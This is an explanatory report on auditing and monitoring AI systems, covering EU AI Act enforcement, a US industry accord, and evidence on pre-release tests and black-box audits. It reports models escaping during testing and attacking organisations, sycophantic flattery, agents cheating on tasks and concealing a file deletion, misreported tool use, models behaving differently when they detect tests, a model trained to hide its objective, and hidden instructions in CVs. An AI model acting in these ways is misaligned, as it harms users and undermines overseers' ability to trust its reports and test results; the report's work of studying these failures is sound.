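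The AI Office plans another online workshop in January 2027, this time on embedded evaluation. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026, the AI Office asks which internal models, training data and incident records embedded evaluators should be able to see, and for how long. It also asks whether a regulator should grade these evaluators, and when a developer may delay or redact a report. The AI Office raises the possibility of rotating individual evaluators, since someone who works beside the same engineers for two years may become reluctant to embarrass them.

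### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their market access and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Refusing to provide information can be enough for a company to be fined.

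In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings. It needs preliminary grounds to think the developer broke the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The developer has at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings before the Commission can fine it. The Commission generally has five years to impose a fine, and that period restarts when it requests access to evaluate a model.

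The first major test involves models that escaped during development. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

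On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

### Are research models covered?

Whether the Act applies to these incidents is disputed (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026; Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, and most of the Act's duties for models fall on companies that have put one on the market. On this reading, a model that only OpenAI's own researchers use is outside the Act, however dangerous it is.

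The opposing argument relies on Article 55, which also requires developers to assess risks from a model's development. Signatories to the Code recognise that this work covers a model's whole life, including development before release. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The argument is strongest for a model version that the company sells or clearly intends to sell.

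It works less well for a model that the company never releases. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that companies cannot assume such models are outside the Act. It notes that, according to OpenAI's technical report, an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident. Recital 97 gives the argument some support, because it says that a company's internal use of its own model may count as putting the model on the market if the use is essential to a product for others or affects people's rights. If OpenAI's research model had helped to build a commercial product, for example, the Commission could argue that the use was essential. OpenAI could answer that lawmakers meant to exclude research.

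Article 2's exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the incidents do not clearly count as such testing, because nobody intended to test the models on Hugging Face's computers. If the exclusion covers a research model, the Commission probably cannot use Article 92 to examine it, and the Code's requirement for an outside evaluation before release never takes effect.

### The White House accord

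On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). They also promised to work on preventing their tools from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.

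The accord contained four commitments without dates. The companies added dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, as reported by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| What each company promised | By the end of |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | December 2026 |
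| A public plan, with dates, for technical controls | December 2026 |
| Basic in-house standards that the controls must meet | January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members, as an aim only | January 2027 |

The companies will "aim" to hold the board meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They committed more firmly to hiring an auditor, but the commitment sets no date for the auditor to finish. A company could therefore meet the deadline by signing a contract on 30 December, even if it received the first findings in 2028.

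The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". This fits the vice president's stated preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). However, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation.

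The EU duty has much more force than the US accord. It applies to any company that puts a sufficiently capable model on the EU market, whether or not the company attended a White House meeting, and the Commission can fine those that fail to comply. Under the Code, a major new model needs its outside evaluation before release. A company that broke the US accord would mainly risk criticism and the administration's displeasure, though it could be liable under ordinary law if it advertised an audit that never took place.

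The two also differ in what an auditor would check. An audit of whether a system works as its designers intended is close to verification. A model could pass it and still give dangerous help to a terrorist, if its designers had not thought to prevent that. The EU duty starts from the risks to the public, regardless of what the designers intended.

The accord may still apply where the EU rules do not. Meta signed the accord, although it had declined to sign the Code. The published commitments refer to models in general, so an auditor could in principle examine research models that a company never sells. Whether auditors do so will depend on the companies' instructions.

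### Mandates elsewhere

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators but does not require them to use any. They must publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could comply by saying so, though this might embarrass it. A false statement could lead to a penalty.

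China requires a security assessment before the launch of public generative AI services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Providers must also register their algorithms with the authorities. The state is partly concerned with political content in that process, so Chinese approval is poor evidence about the risks that the EU's evaluators examine.

### The case for outside evaluation

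No developer employs leading experts on every risk, and a company with excellent machine-learning engineers may have nobody who has worked in a high-security virus laboratory. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society, argues in its comment *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* that outside evaluation supplies a broader range of expertise and makes people more willing to trust the results.

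Trust matters because the people at risk cannot check the model themselves. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026, 73% of US respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. A company's statement that its own tests found no problem is unlikely to reassure many of them. The CV-screening vendor also has to rely on other people's tests, since it could not afford to test the model for every serious risk.

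A developer assessing its own model may also read an ambiguous result generously. For example, if its staff find that the model helps beginners with seven of ten steps towards a biological weapon, they might conclude that the remaining three are the hard ones and approve the release. An outsider with no financial stake in the company might ask how soon the next version will be able to help with those three. The outsider's concern could be mistaken, but the people who decide on the release should at least hear it.

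### Cost, secrecy and the shortage of evaluators

Industry bodies called the external risk assessments in the third draft of the Code "burdensome", according to *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*, a March 2025 note by the law firm Slaughter and May. The fee for an evaluation is fairly small for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model. Delay is the more serious burden, since four weeks can be a long time if a competitor is about to release a similar model.

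The final Code limits this burden. Developers do not have to repeat assessments that are still appropriate, and small companies may qualify for simpler ways to comply. A developer can also let evaluators start before training is complete, but they would then have to check whether the finished model behaves differently.

The need for secrecy is a better objection to outside evaluation. The weights of a leading model are valuable to competitors and foreign intelligence services, and each additional person with access adds to the risk of a leak. Test results can also be dangerous if they show which questions get useful answers about weapons. Evaluators can reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises or hardware, without taking a copy of the weights. The Commission must assess an expert's security arrangements before making an appointment. But if it uses its power to disable logging,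 the developer cannot see what evaluators do and may fail to notice a theft.

The shortage of qualified evaluators is the problem that better rules are least able to fix. The AI Office's workshop in July had 20 places, which doesn't tell us how many organisations can do the work, but the field is clearly small. A good evaluator of biological risk needs to understand both virology and language models, and developers are eager to hire people who do. The Code's second exception covers companies that search in good faith and find no qualified evaluator.

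Stricter independence rules would make the shortage worse. Most people who have tested the leading models did so while working for the developers or under contract to them. If the Commission automatically rejected everyone with such a contract in the previous 12 months, it might be left with experts who had never tested a comparable model. Reviewing the contracts case by case is a sensible compromise for now. The six US companies that need an auditor by 31 December will recruit from much the same group.

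## Do tests before release show how a model behaves in use?

Outside evaluators hired under the EU's Code of Practice do most of their work before a model's release, and the CV-screening vendor assesses its software before selling it. A customer or regulator can mostly rely on the test records if such tests reliably predict behaviour in use. Otherwise, someone has to test the software while recruiters are using it.

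### Why behaviour changes after release

The hospital's applicants may differ from the people whose CVs the vendor used for testing. A ranking that works for nurses who trained locally may do badly with those who trained abroad. Language models can also give different answers to the same input, so a short test can easily miss a fault that affects one application in a thousand.

The developer may change the model without telling its customers. OpenAI did not announce an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Outsiders can sometimes test whether a service still supplies the model it promised, but a customer who doesn't know about a change has little reason to run such a test.

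Behaviour can also change when the model stays the same. A system prompt is the standing instructions that a company gives a model along with each user's request. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, that limited most final answers to 100 words. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. It removed the line four days after release (Anthropic, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*). An equally small edit to the CV-screening vendor's instructions could alter its ranking.

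Users and software also influence each other. If recruiters open only the top 20 CVs, and the vendor later tunes its formula to match their shortlists, the tuned formula will partly reflect its own earlier rankings.

### NIST's study of monitoring

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops on monitoring in April and May 2025, with 33 people from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 participants from NIST's AI consortium. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-4) combines the discussions with a review of 87 papers and divides monitoring into six categories.

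| Category | What someone might monitor in the CV-screening software |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the scores still agree with ward managers' judgements |
| Operations | Whether the service stays available and responds on time |
| Human factors | Whether recruiters still read low-ranked CVs |
| Security | Whether applicants hide instructions to the model in their CVs |
| Compliance | Whether the ranking breaks the law on age discrimination |
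| Large-scale impacts | Whether older nurses lose work across a region because many hospitals use the same software |

Participants complained that they had no trusted standards for what to measure or how. They often had no correct answers to check a live system's outputs against, and found it hard to tell when performance was drifting. Rao and colleagues found more gaps in human factors than in any other category, including a poor understanding of how people change their behaviour when they use AI. Information is also scattered among organisations that have little incentive to share bad news, as with the developer, the vendor and the hospital.

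These findings come from practitioners' opinions and a selection of papers, so they show where people have trouble with monitoring but not how often it fails.

Rao and colleagues list as an open question one participant's "What is the difference between monitoring and an audit?" A workable answer is that monitoring produces ongoing measurements, while an auditor compares evidence with stated criteria and reaches a finding. An auditor can use the provider's monitoring data as evidence, but then sees only what the provider chose to measure. Participants also noted that outside evaluations are often one-off, and one asked why anyone should trust companies' internal compliance monitoring after so many compliance failures.

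### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a US supplier of health-records software, sells a model that calculates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff. Hundreds of US hospitals were using the model when Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on patient records from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covers 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019.

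The usual measure for such a model is the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Wong, Otles and colleagues found 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%, although it raised an alert for 18% of all hospitalised patients. When it raised an alert, the patient had a 12% chance of having sepsis during the rest of the stay.

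Epic disputed the study, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, thought Epic had used a poor definition of sepsis, though he did not think its analysis was wrong. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. It had therefore trained the model to predict which cases doctors would recognise and when. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and left out scores produced after a clinician had acted.

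In the terms of NIST's Playbook, this was mainly a problem of construct validity. Monitoring the model in use might not have revealed it, because repeating the test every month with Epic's definition could have given a reassuring result each time.

Conditions also changed after the study period. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that the new mix of patients may have made the model less accurate, but adds that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when resources are short. Results also differed greatly between hospitals. The outside validations cited in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* put the AUC of Epic's first model between 0.47, which is worse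 than guessing, and 0.83.

In 2022, Epic released a rebuilt model that addressed the criticisms of its method and could be tuned on each hospital's own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests. This time the developer's figures were a good guide, at least on this measure. But the researchers followed Epic's advice to ignore some scores from the first hour of a visit, which removed between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases from the comparison.

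A hospital would still need to test the new model locally. To catch 60% of the remaining cases, the Michigan hospital had to set its alert threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases. Even with the right threshold for each site, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, four years after the study that criticised it.

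### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

OpenAI finished releasing its GPT-4o update on Friday, 25 April 2025. The update had done well in tests of abilities such as maths and coding, and of chat performance and personality. It was one of a handful of candidates with the best scores for intelligence and safety, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. OpenAI had then run an A/B test, giving the update to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those given the update liked it and were more likely to come back every day.

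Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. The company had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and its managers gave more weight to the favorable metrics than to the testers' impressions.

Users complained almost at once. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged that the update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. On Sunday night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted less than a week, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

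In its early assessment, OpenAI blamed a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users had given a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The A/B test had much the same weakness, since it also measured whether users were pleased. A larger A/B test would probably have given the same misleading result, only more precisely.

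The correction was also less complete than it looked, because OpenAI went back to a version from late March that was itself among "the last couple of" updates its chief executive, Sam Altman, described as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress.

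### How far better tests can predict use

OpenAI has since tried to make its tests more like real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an older model, removed the last answer and had the new model write its own. An automated grader counted how often the new answers showed problems such as disallowed content or lies about tool use. After release, the researchers ran the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compared the rates. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026.

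When the rate of a problem rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. The researchers could compare the simulation with OpenAI's standard test only for disallowed content. The standard test, which uses prompts that have caused trouble before, was right 54% of the time, hardly better than chance, compared with 92% for the simulation. Tests like this are still useful for finding severe failures that rarely occur in ordinary conversations, because a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

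One problem with conventional tests is that models can recognise them and may behave better as a result. When the researchers showed transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2, it classified at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, but only about 5% of those from real conversations.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that every problem would stay as common as before. Its worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and found 35.2. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to reduce.

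A good forecast can also go out of date. For the typical problem, its rate varied more during the life of one model than between that model and the next. Changes to system prompts and other adjustments may explain some of this variation, but customers still experience it.

Outsiders cannot easily repeat the work because they lack the private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, instead used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Their predictions were wrong by a factor of about three on average, which is accurate enough to separate common problems from rare ones. The errors were about 37 times larger for problems connected with agentic work, in which a model uses tools over many steps, than for other problems.

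The CV-screening vendor would learn little from OpenAI's figures, because Williams and colleagues excluded traffic from companies that connect their own software to the model. But it could use the same method by testing each update on last quarter's real nursing applications instead of a fixed set of CVs, if its contract and privacy law allow it to keep those applications.

### Can the provider do the monitoring alone?

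The best argument for leaving monitoring to the provider is speed. A provider can see how its product is performing everywhere and change it within hours, while an outside auditor would need longer just to negotiate access. Article 72 of the EU AI Act makes providers of high-risk systems responsible for this monitoring. The GPT-4o case supports the argument to some extent, since OpenAI withdrew the update within days without an auditor telling it to. However, users made the problem obvious, after the company's own measurements had supported the release.

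In August and September 2025, three technical faults made some answers from Anthropic's Claude models worse. One fault, which began on 5 August, sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. The share reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August, and the fault lasted until Anthropic started to release a fix on 4 September. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company's evaluations did not capture the decline that users were reporting, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed. An outsider could have noticed that the answers were getting worse, but only Anthropic could have traced the cause to its servers. The company has since decided to run quality tests continuously on the systems that customers use.

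In both companies' cases, users could see the fault, because programmers notice broken code and many people notice absurd praise. The sepsis case is harder for the provider's argument. A nurse who receives too many alerts can complain, but nobody receives an alert about a patient the model missed. Finding those patients required researchers with access to medical records and a definition of sepsis that Epic had not chosen.

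Hiring software is closer to the sepsis model than to ChatGPT, because recruiters never meet the good applicants it ranked too low. The vendor should monitor its software, since probably no one else will check every update, but it could track the wrong measure for years without receiving a complaint. An outsider who chose a different measure and tested the current version once a year would add more than one who reviewed the vendor's charts every week.

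Williams and colleagues suggest that developers publish their predictions before a release and the observed rates afterwards. The hospital could similarly ask the vendor for a predicted age gap with each update and a measured one three months later. An auditor could then check how the vendor calculated both figures and whether its predictions were accurate.

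## Can an auditor judge a model by its outputs alone?

An outsider can measure the age gap in the CV-screening software with a customer account and some invented CVs. The vendor doesn't have to cooperate or share its code or weights, although its terms of use might forbid such tests. The tests cover the complete product that recruiters use, including the vendor's instructions, scoring formula and filters, which someone who examined only the model's weights would miss.

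Black-box access, without any view of the code, can be enough for a strong finding. Suppose a vendor claims in its brochure that age does not affect which applicants its model shortlists. An auditor submits 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in date of birth. In 90 pairs, only one applicant is shortlisted, and in 75 of those 90 the older applicant loses. If age made no difference, the chance of such an uneven split would be less than one in a billion, so the auditor has refuted the vendor's claim.

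The auditor could then run the same pairs through four rival products. Buyers rarely get such comparisons from published results. In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 100,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). For 98.2% of model-benchmark combinations, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their figures differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 52% of cases.

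Having one outside evaluator use one method avoids much of this problem. The settings still matter, and an international network of government testing institutes has written guidance on them for third-party evaluators. According to the UK government's AI Security Institute in its post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers both how evaluators generate outputs and how they score them.

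### Gray Swan's tracker of cheating agents

On 1 December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public record of its own tests. One of them measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks by satisfying the check without properly doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams of programmers. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

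Gray Swan puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models on this test, including these:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
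| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A company choosing an agent to manage its files can learn a lot from this table, and producing it didn't require any developer to open its records. The small differences between models are less reliable. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon could be luck, but its lead over Grok 4.7 could not. Running the same 25 scenarios more times would narrow the interval only to a limited extent, because repeating a scenario gives weak evidence about how a model would behave in a new one.

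The rates also depend on what the tester counts as cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. In its computer-security tests, AISI counts any shortcut that is outside the task's scope or banned by the rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, in 475 runs each, GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1% of the time and Claude 4.7 Opus 9.1%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Gray Swan's because the tasks and the definition of cheating differ.

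A small chess experiment shows that the wording of a test can affect a model's behavior. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Minh Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra model that the test would measure "your ability" to play. The model used a chess program in all 20 games and never disclosed it. When the instructions defined ability as requiring the model to rely on its own thinking, it used the program in none of five games. The first result might be cheating or a fair reading of an ambiguous instruction, so an auditor should define the ability being measured before running the test.

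### How much a clean record supports

Suppose an auditor runs *n* independent tests and finds no failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor looks for the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the solution is approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At any higher failure rate, the chance of a clean record would be less than 5%, so statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound.

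| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per day at that rate, with a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

An auditor who sees no failures in 3,000 tests can support the claim that the model's failure rate is below 0.1%. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests cannot rule out about 1,000 failures a day in a product with a million daily uses. A single failure in the 3,000 tests would raise the upper bound to about 0.16%.

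Whether a failure rate of up to 0.1% is acceptable depends on the use. A hospital that ranks 400 applicants a year would expect at most one failure every two and a half years. For a chatbot that might explain how to make a nerve agent, even one failure could be too many, and no practical number of random tests could rule one out.

The calculation assumes that tests are independent, which may be false for agents that work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, placed AI agents in networks of 256. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Because failures cluster in this way, finding no cheating among 256 agents in one network is weaker evidence than finding none in 256 separate tests.

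It also assumes that the auditor recognises every failure. If the grading catches only half of them, 3,000 clean results support a bound of 0.2% instead of 0.1%. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) points out that human inspectors and AI graders can both be unreliable at spotting cheating. It builds opportunities for cheating into the tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one. AISI found models' reports of their own cheating unreliable, so asking the agent is not a substitute.

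Finally, the auditor must report every series of tests. Suppose a product's true failure rate is 0.1%. A series of 3,000 tests has only a 5% chance of finding no failures. But a vendor that commissioned 20 such series would have a 64% chance of getting at least one report with no failures to show its customers, so customers should ask how many audits the vendor commissioned.

### When the inputs differ from real use

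The bound applies to the mix of inputs that the auditor tested. Suppose the auditor used 3,000 neatly typed CVs, but 10% of the hospital's applicants send scans and the software fails on a fifth of those. The failure rate at the hospital is then at least 2%, which is 20 times the bound, even though the auditor's arithmetic was correct.

An average failure rate can also hide a high rate in a small group. If nurses over 60 who trained abroad make up 1% of applicants, a random sample of 3,000 CVs contains about 30 of them. Thirty tests without a failure support only the claim that the group's failure rate is below 10%. An auditor concerned about this group should submit several thousand CVs from such applicants and report their failure rate separately.

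Conditions that seem incidental can change the result. In Vaid's study, agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% did so if the teammate's cheat had been accepted. A customer who plans to run agents in teams therefore can't rely on clean results from testing them alone.

Attackers are a harder problem because they look for the inputs that fail. In a public competition that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to try to break AI models' safeguards. They succeeded in 2.8% of attempts, but only 1,179 of them succeeded at all. The average combines a skilled minority with a majority who never succeeded, so it is a poor guide to what a determined expert would achieve. The CV-screening vendor has the same problem with applicants who hide instructions in their CVs. If one of them posts a working trick online, others can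 copy it, and its frequency in last year's applications no longer predicts how often the vendor will see it.

### Whether customers get the model that the auditor tested

A black-box auditor sees replies from a service and usually has to trust the provider about which model produced them. The provider may switch to a cheaper version, or change the model for everyone a week after the audit.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed a statistical check in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, collects several answers to each prompt from both, and measures how much the two sets of answers differ. If they differ by more than the model's usual random variation would explain, the tester concludes that the service is not running the same model in the same way.

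The best test in one study detected a typical alteration to a model about 77% of the time, using an average of ten answers per prompt. In the summer of 2024, the researchers applied it to 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven of the services gave answers measurably different from those of Meta's published weights. This doesn't prove that the companies cheated their customers, since a company might have stored the weights with less numerical precision to cut costs, or added a hidden watermark to the text. But a customer who relied on published test results for Llama would have been using a slightly different model from the one tested.

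The method needs a trusted copy of the model, which an outsider can get for Llama but not for a model whose developer keeps the weights secret. Without a copy, an auditor can save answers from the day of the audit and compare them with later ones. This would detect a change over time, but not whether the provider gave the auditor a special version from the start.

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues tested several ways to detect whether a provider has substituted a different model. Methods based on text alone struggled with subtle changes and with providers that tried to evade detection. The probabilities a model assigns to each word were better evidence, but many services do not reveal them. They also considered hardware that can certify which software it is running, but this would require the provider's cooperation.

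Partial substitution is especially easy to miss. The routing fault that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 initially affected 0.8% of requests to one of its models. If an auditor had sent 100 requests at that time, there would have been about a 45% chance that none were misrouted.

### Providers and models that know the test

A provider that knows an auditor's questions can adjust its model to do well on them. It may do so without intending to deceive, because engineers tend to work on what their managers measure. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund et al., 2024) therefore suggests that evaluation standards require assurance that developers have not used the test data to build the system.

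In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised official emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only then. Researchers had noticed the discrepancy without the source code, by measuring exhaust from cars on the road, a test the manufacturer had not prepared for. An AI auditor can get some of the same protection by writing new questions each time and using an ordinary customer's account, as EU market surveillance authorities may do under a cover identity. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, but this also prevents readers from judging the scenarios.

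A model may recognise a test and behave differently, as OpenAI's comparison of conventional tests with real conversations suggested. A larger sample does not solve this, because if a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, 3,000 clean results put a bound only on its failure rate during tests, not in deployment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

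A model can recognise that it is being tested without understanding what the test is for. When a model in an assessment by the evaluator Apollo Research tried to work out the test's purpose, it was completely wrong about 70% of the time, according to Forkast. In those cases its behaviour was a poor sample of normal use, but it didn't successfully deceive the evaluator either. Test recognition is probably less of a problem for the CV-screening software, because an invented CV can look just like a real one.

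### What auditors find with deeper access

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues against relying on outputs alone. An auditor who sees only outputs can find failures but not their causes, so they can't easily predict where else failures will occur. An auditor with the weights can search systematically for inputs that make the model fail. They can also briefly train a copy further to see whether it has abilities that its outputs don't normally show. The researchers also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to documents, training data and internal test results.

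Their argument is strongest for claims about what a model cannot do. When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release, it accessed the model through an API and gave it 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities from the tests alone. METR also used past trends and some information from Anthropic to judge what the model probably could not do.

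An experiment at Anthropic compared auditors with different access to a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained the model to seek high scores from the automated grader used in its training, even by exploiting the grader's known mistakes, and to hide this objective. For example, the grader wrongly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it did not belong. Four teams who knew nothing about the hidden objective then investigated the model.

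Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found its objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read the replies, and it failed. This is good evidence that outputs alone can be insufficient, but four teams and one artificial model are a small sample. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so its failure does not show which mattered more. Outputs can still help an auditor. The model revealed its objective more readily when the researchers made it write the user's side of a conversation, though many commercial services do not let customers do that.

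Auditors can also learn more without access to the model's weights if the developer lets them test a different version. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, received several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. OpenAI relies on the model to refuse dangerous requests and on separate filters to block them. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version, tested with the filters off, that rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all such requests.

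Every version with the full safeguards refused these requests every time. An auditor with an ordinary account would therefore have reported a perfect result and missed that one of the two protections was hardly working. This matters even more for models whose weights anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards. Paskov and colleagues criticised Meta's tests of Llama 3 for ignoring this possibility.

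Some evidence lies outside the model. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a low risk that its models would cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report. They did not test a model for the review or have employee-like access.

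Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models' abilities were limited. They were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. A few examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A black-box test could not have shown them this, since the monitoring takes place inside the company. Access to a company's documents can therefore sometimes matter more than access to a model's weights.

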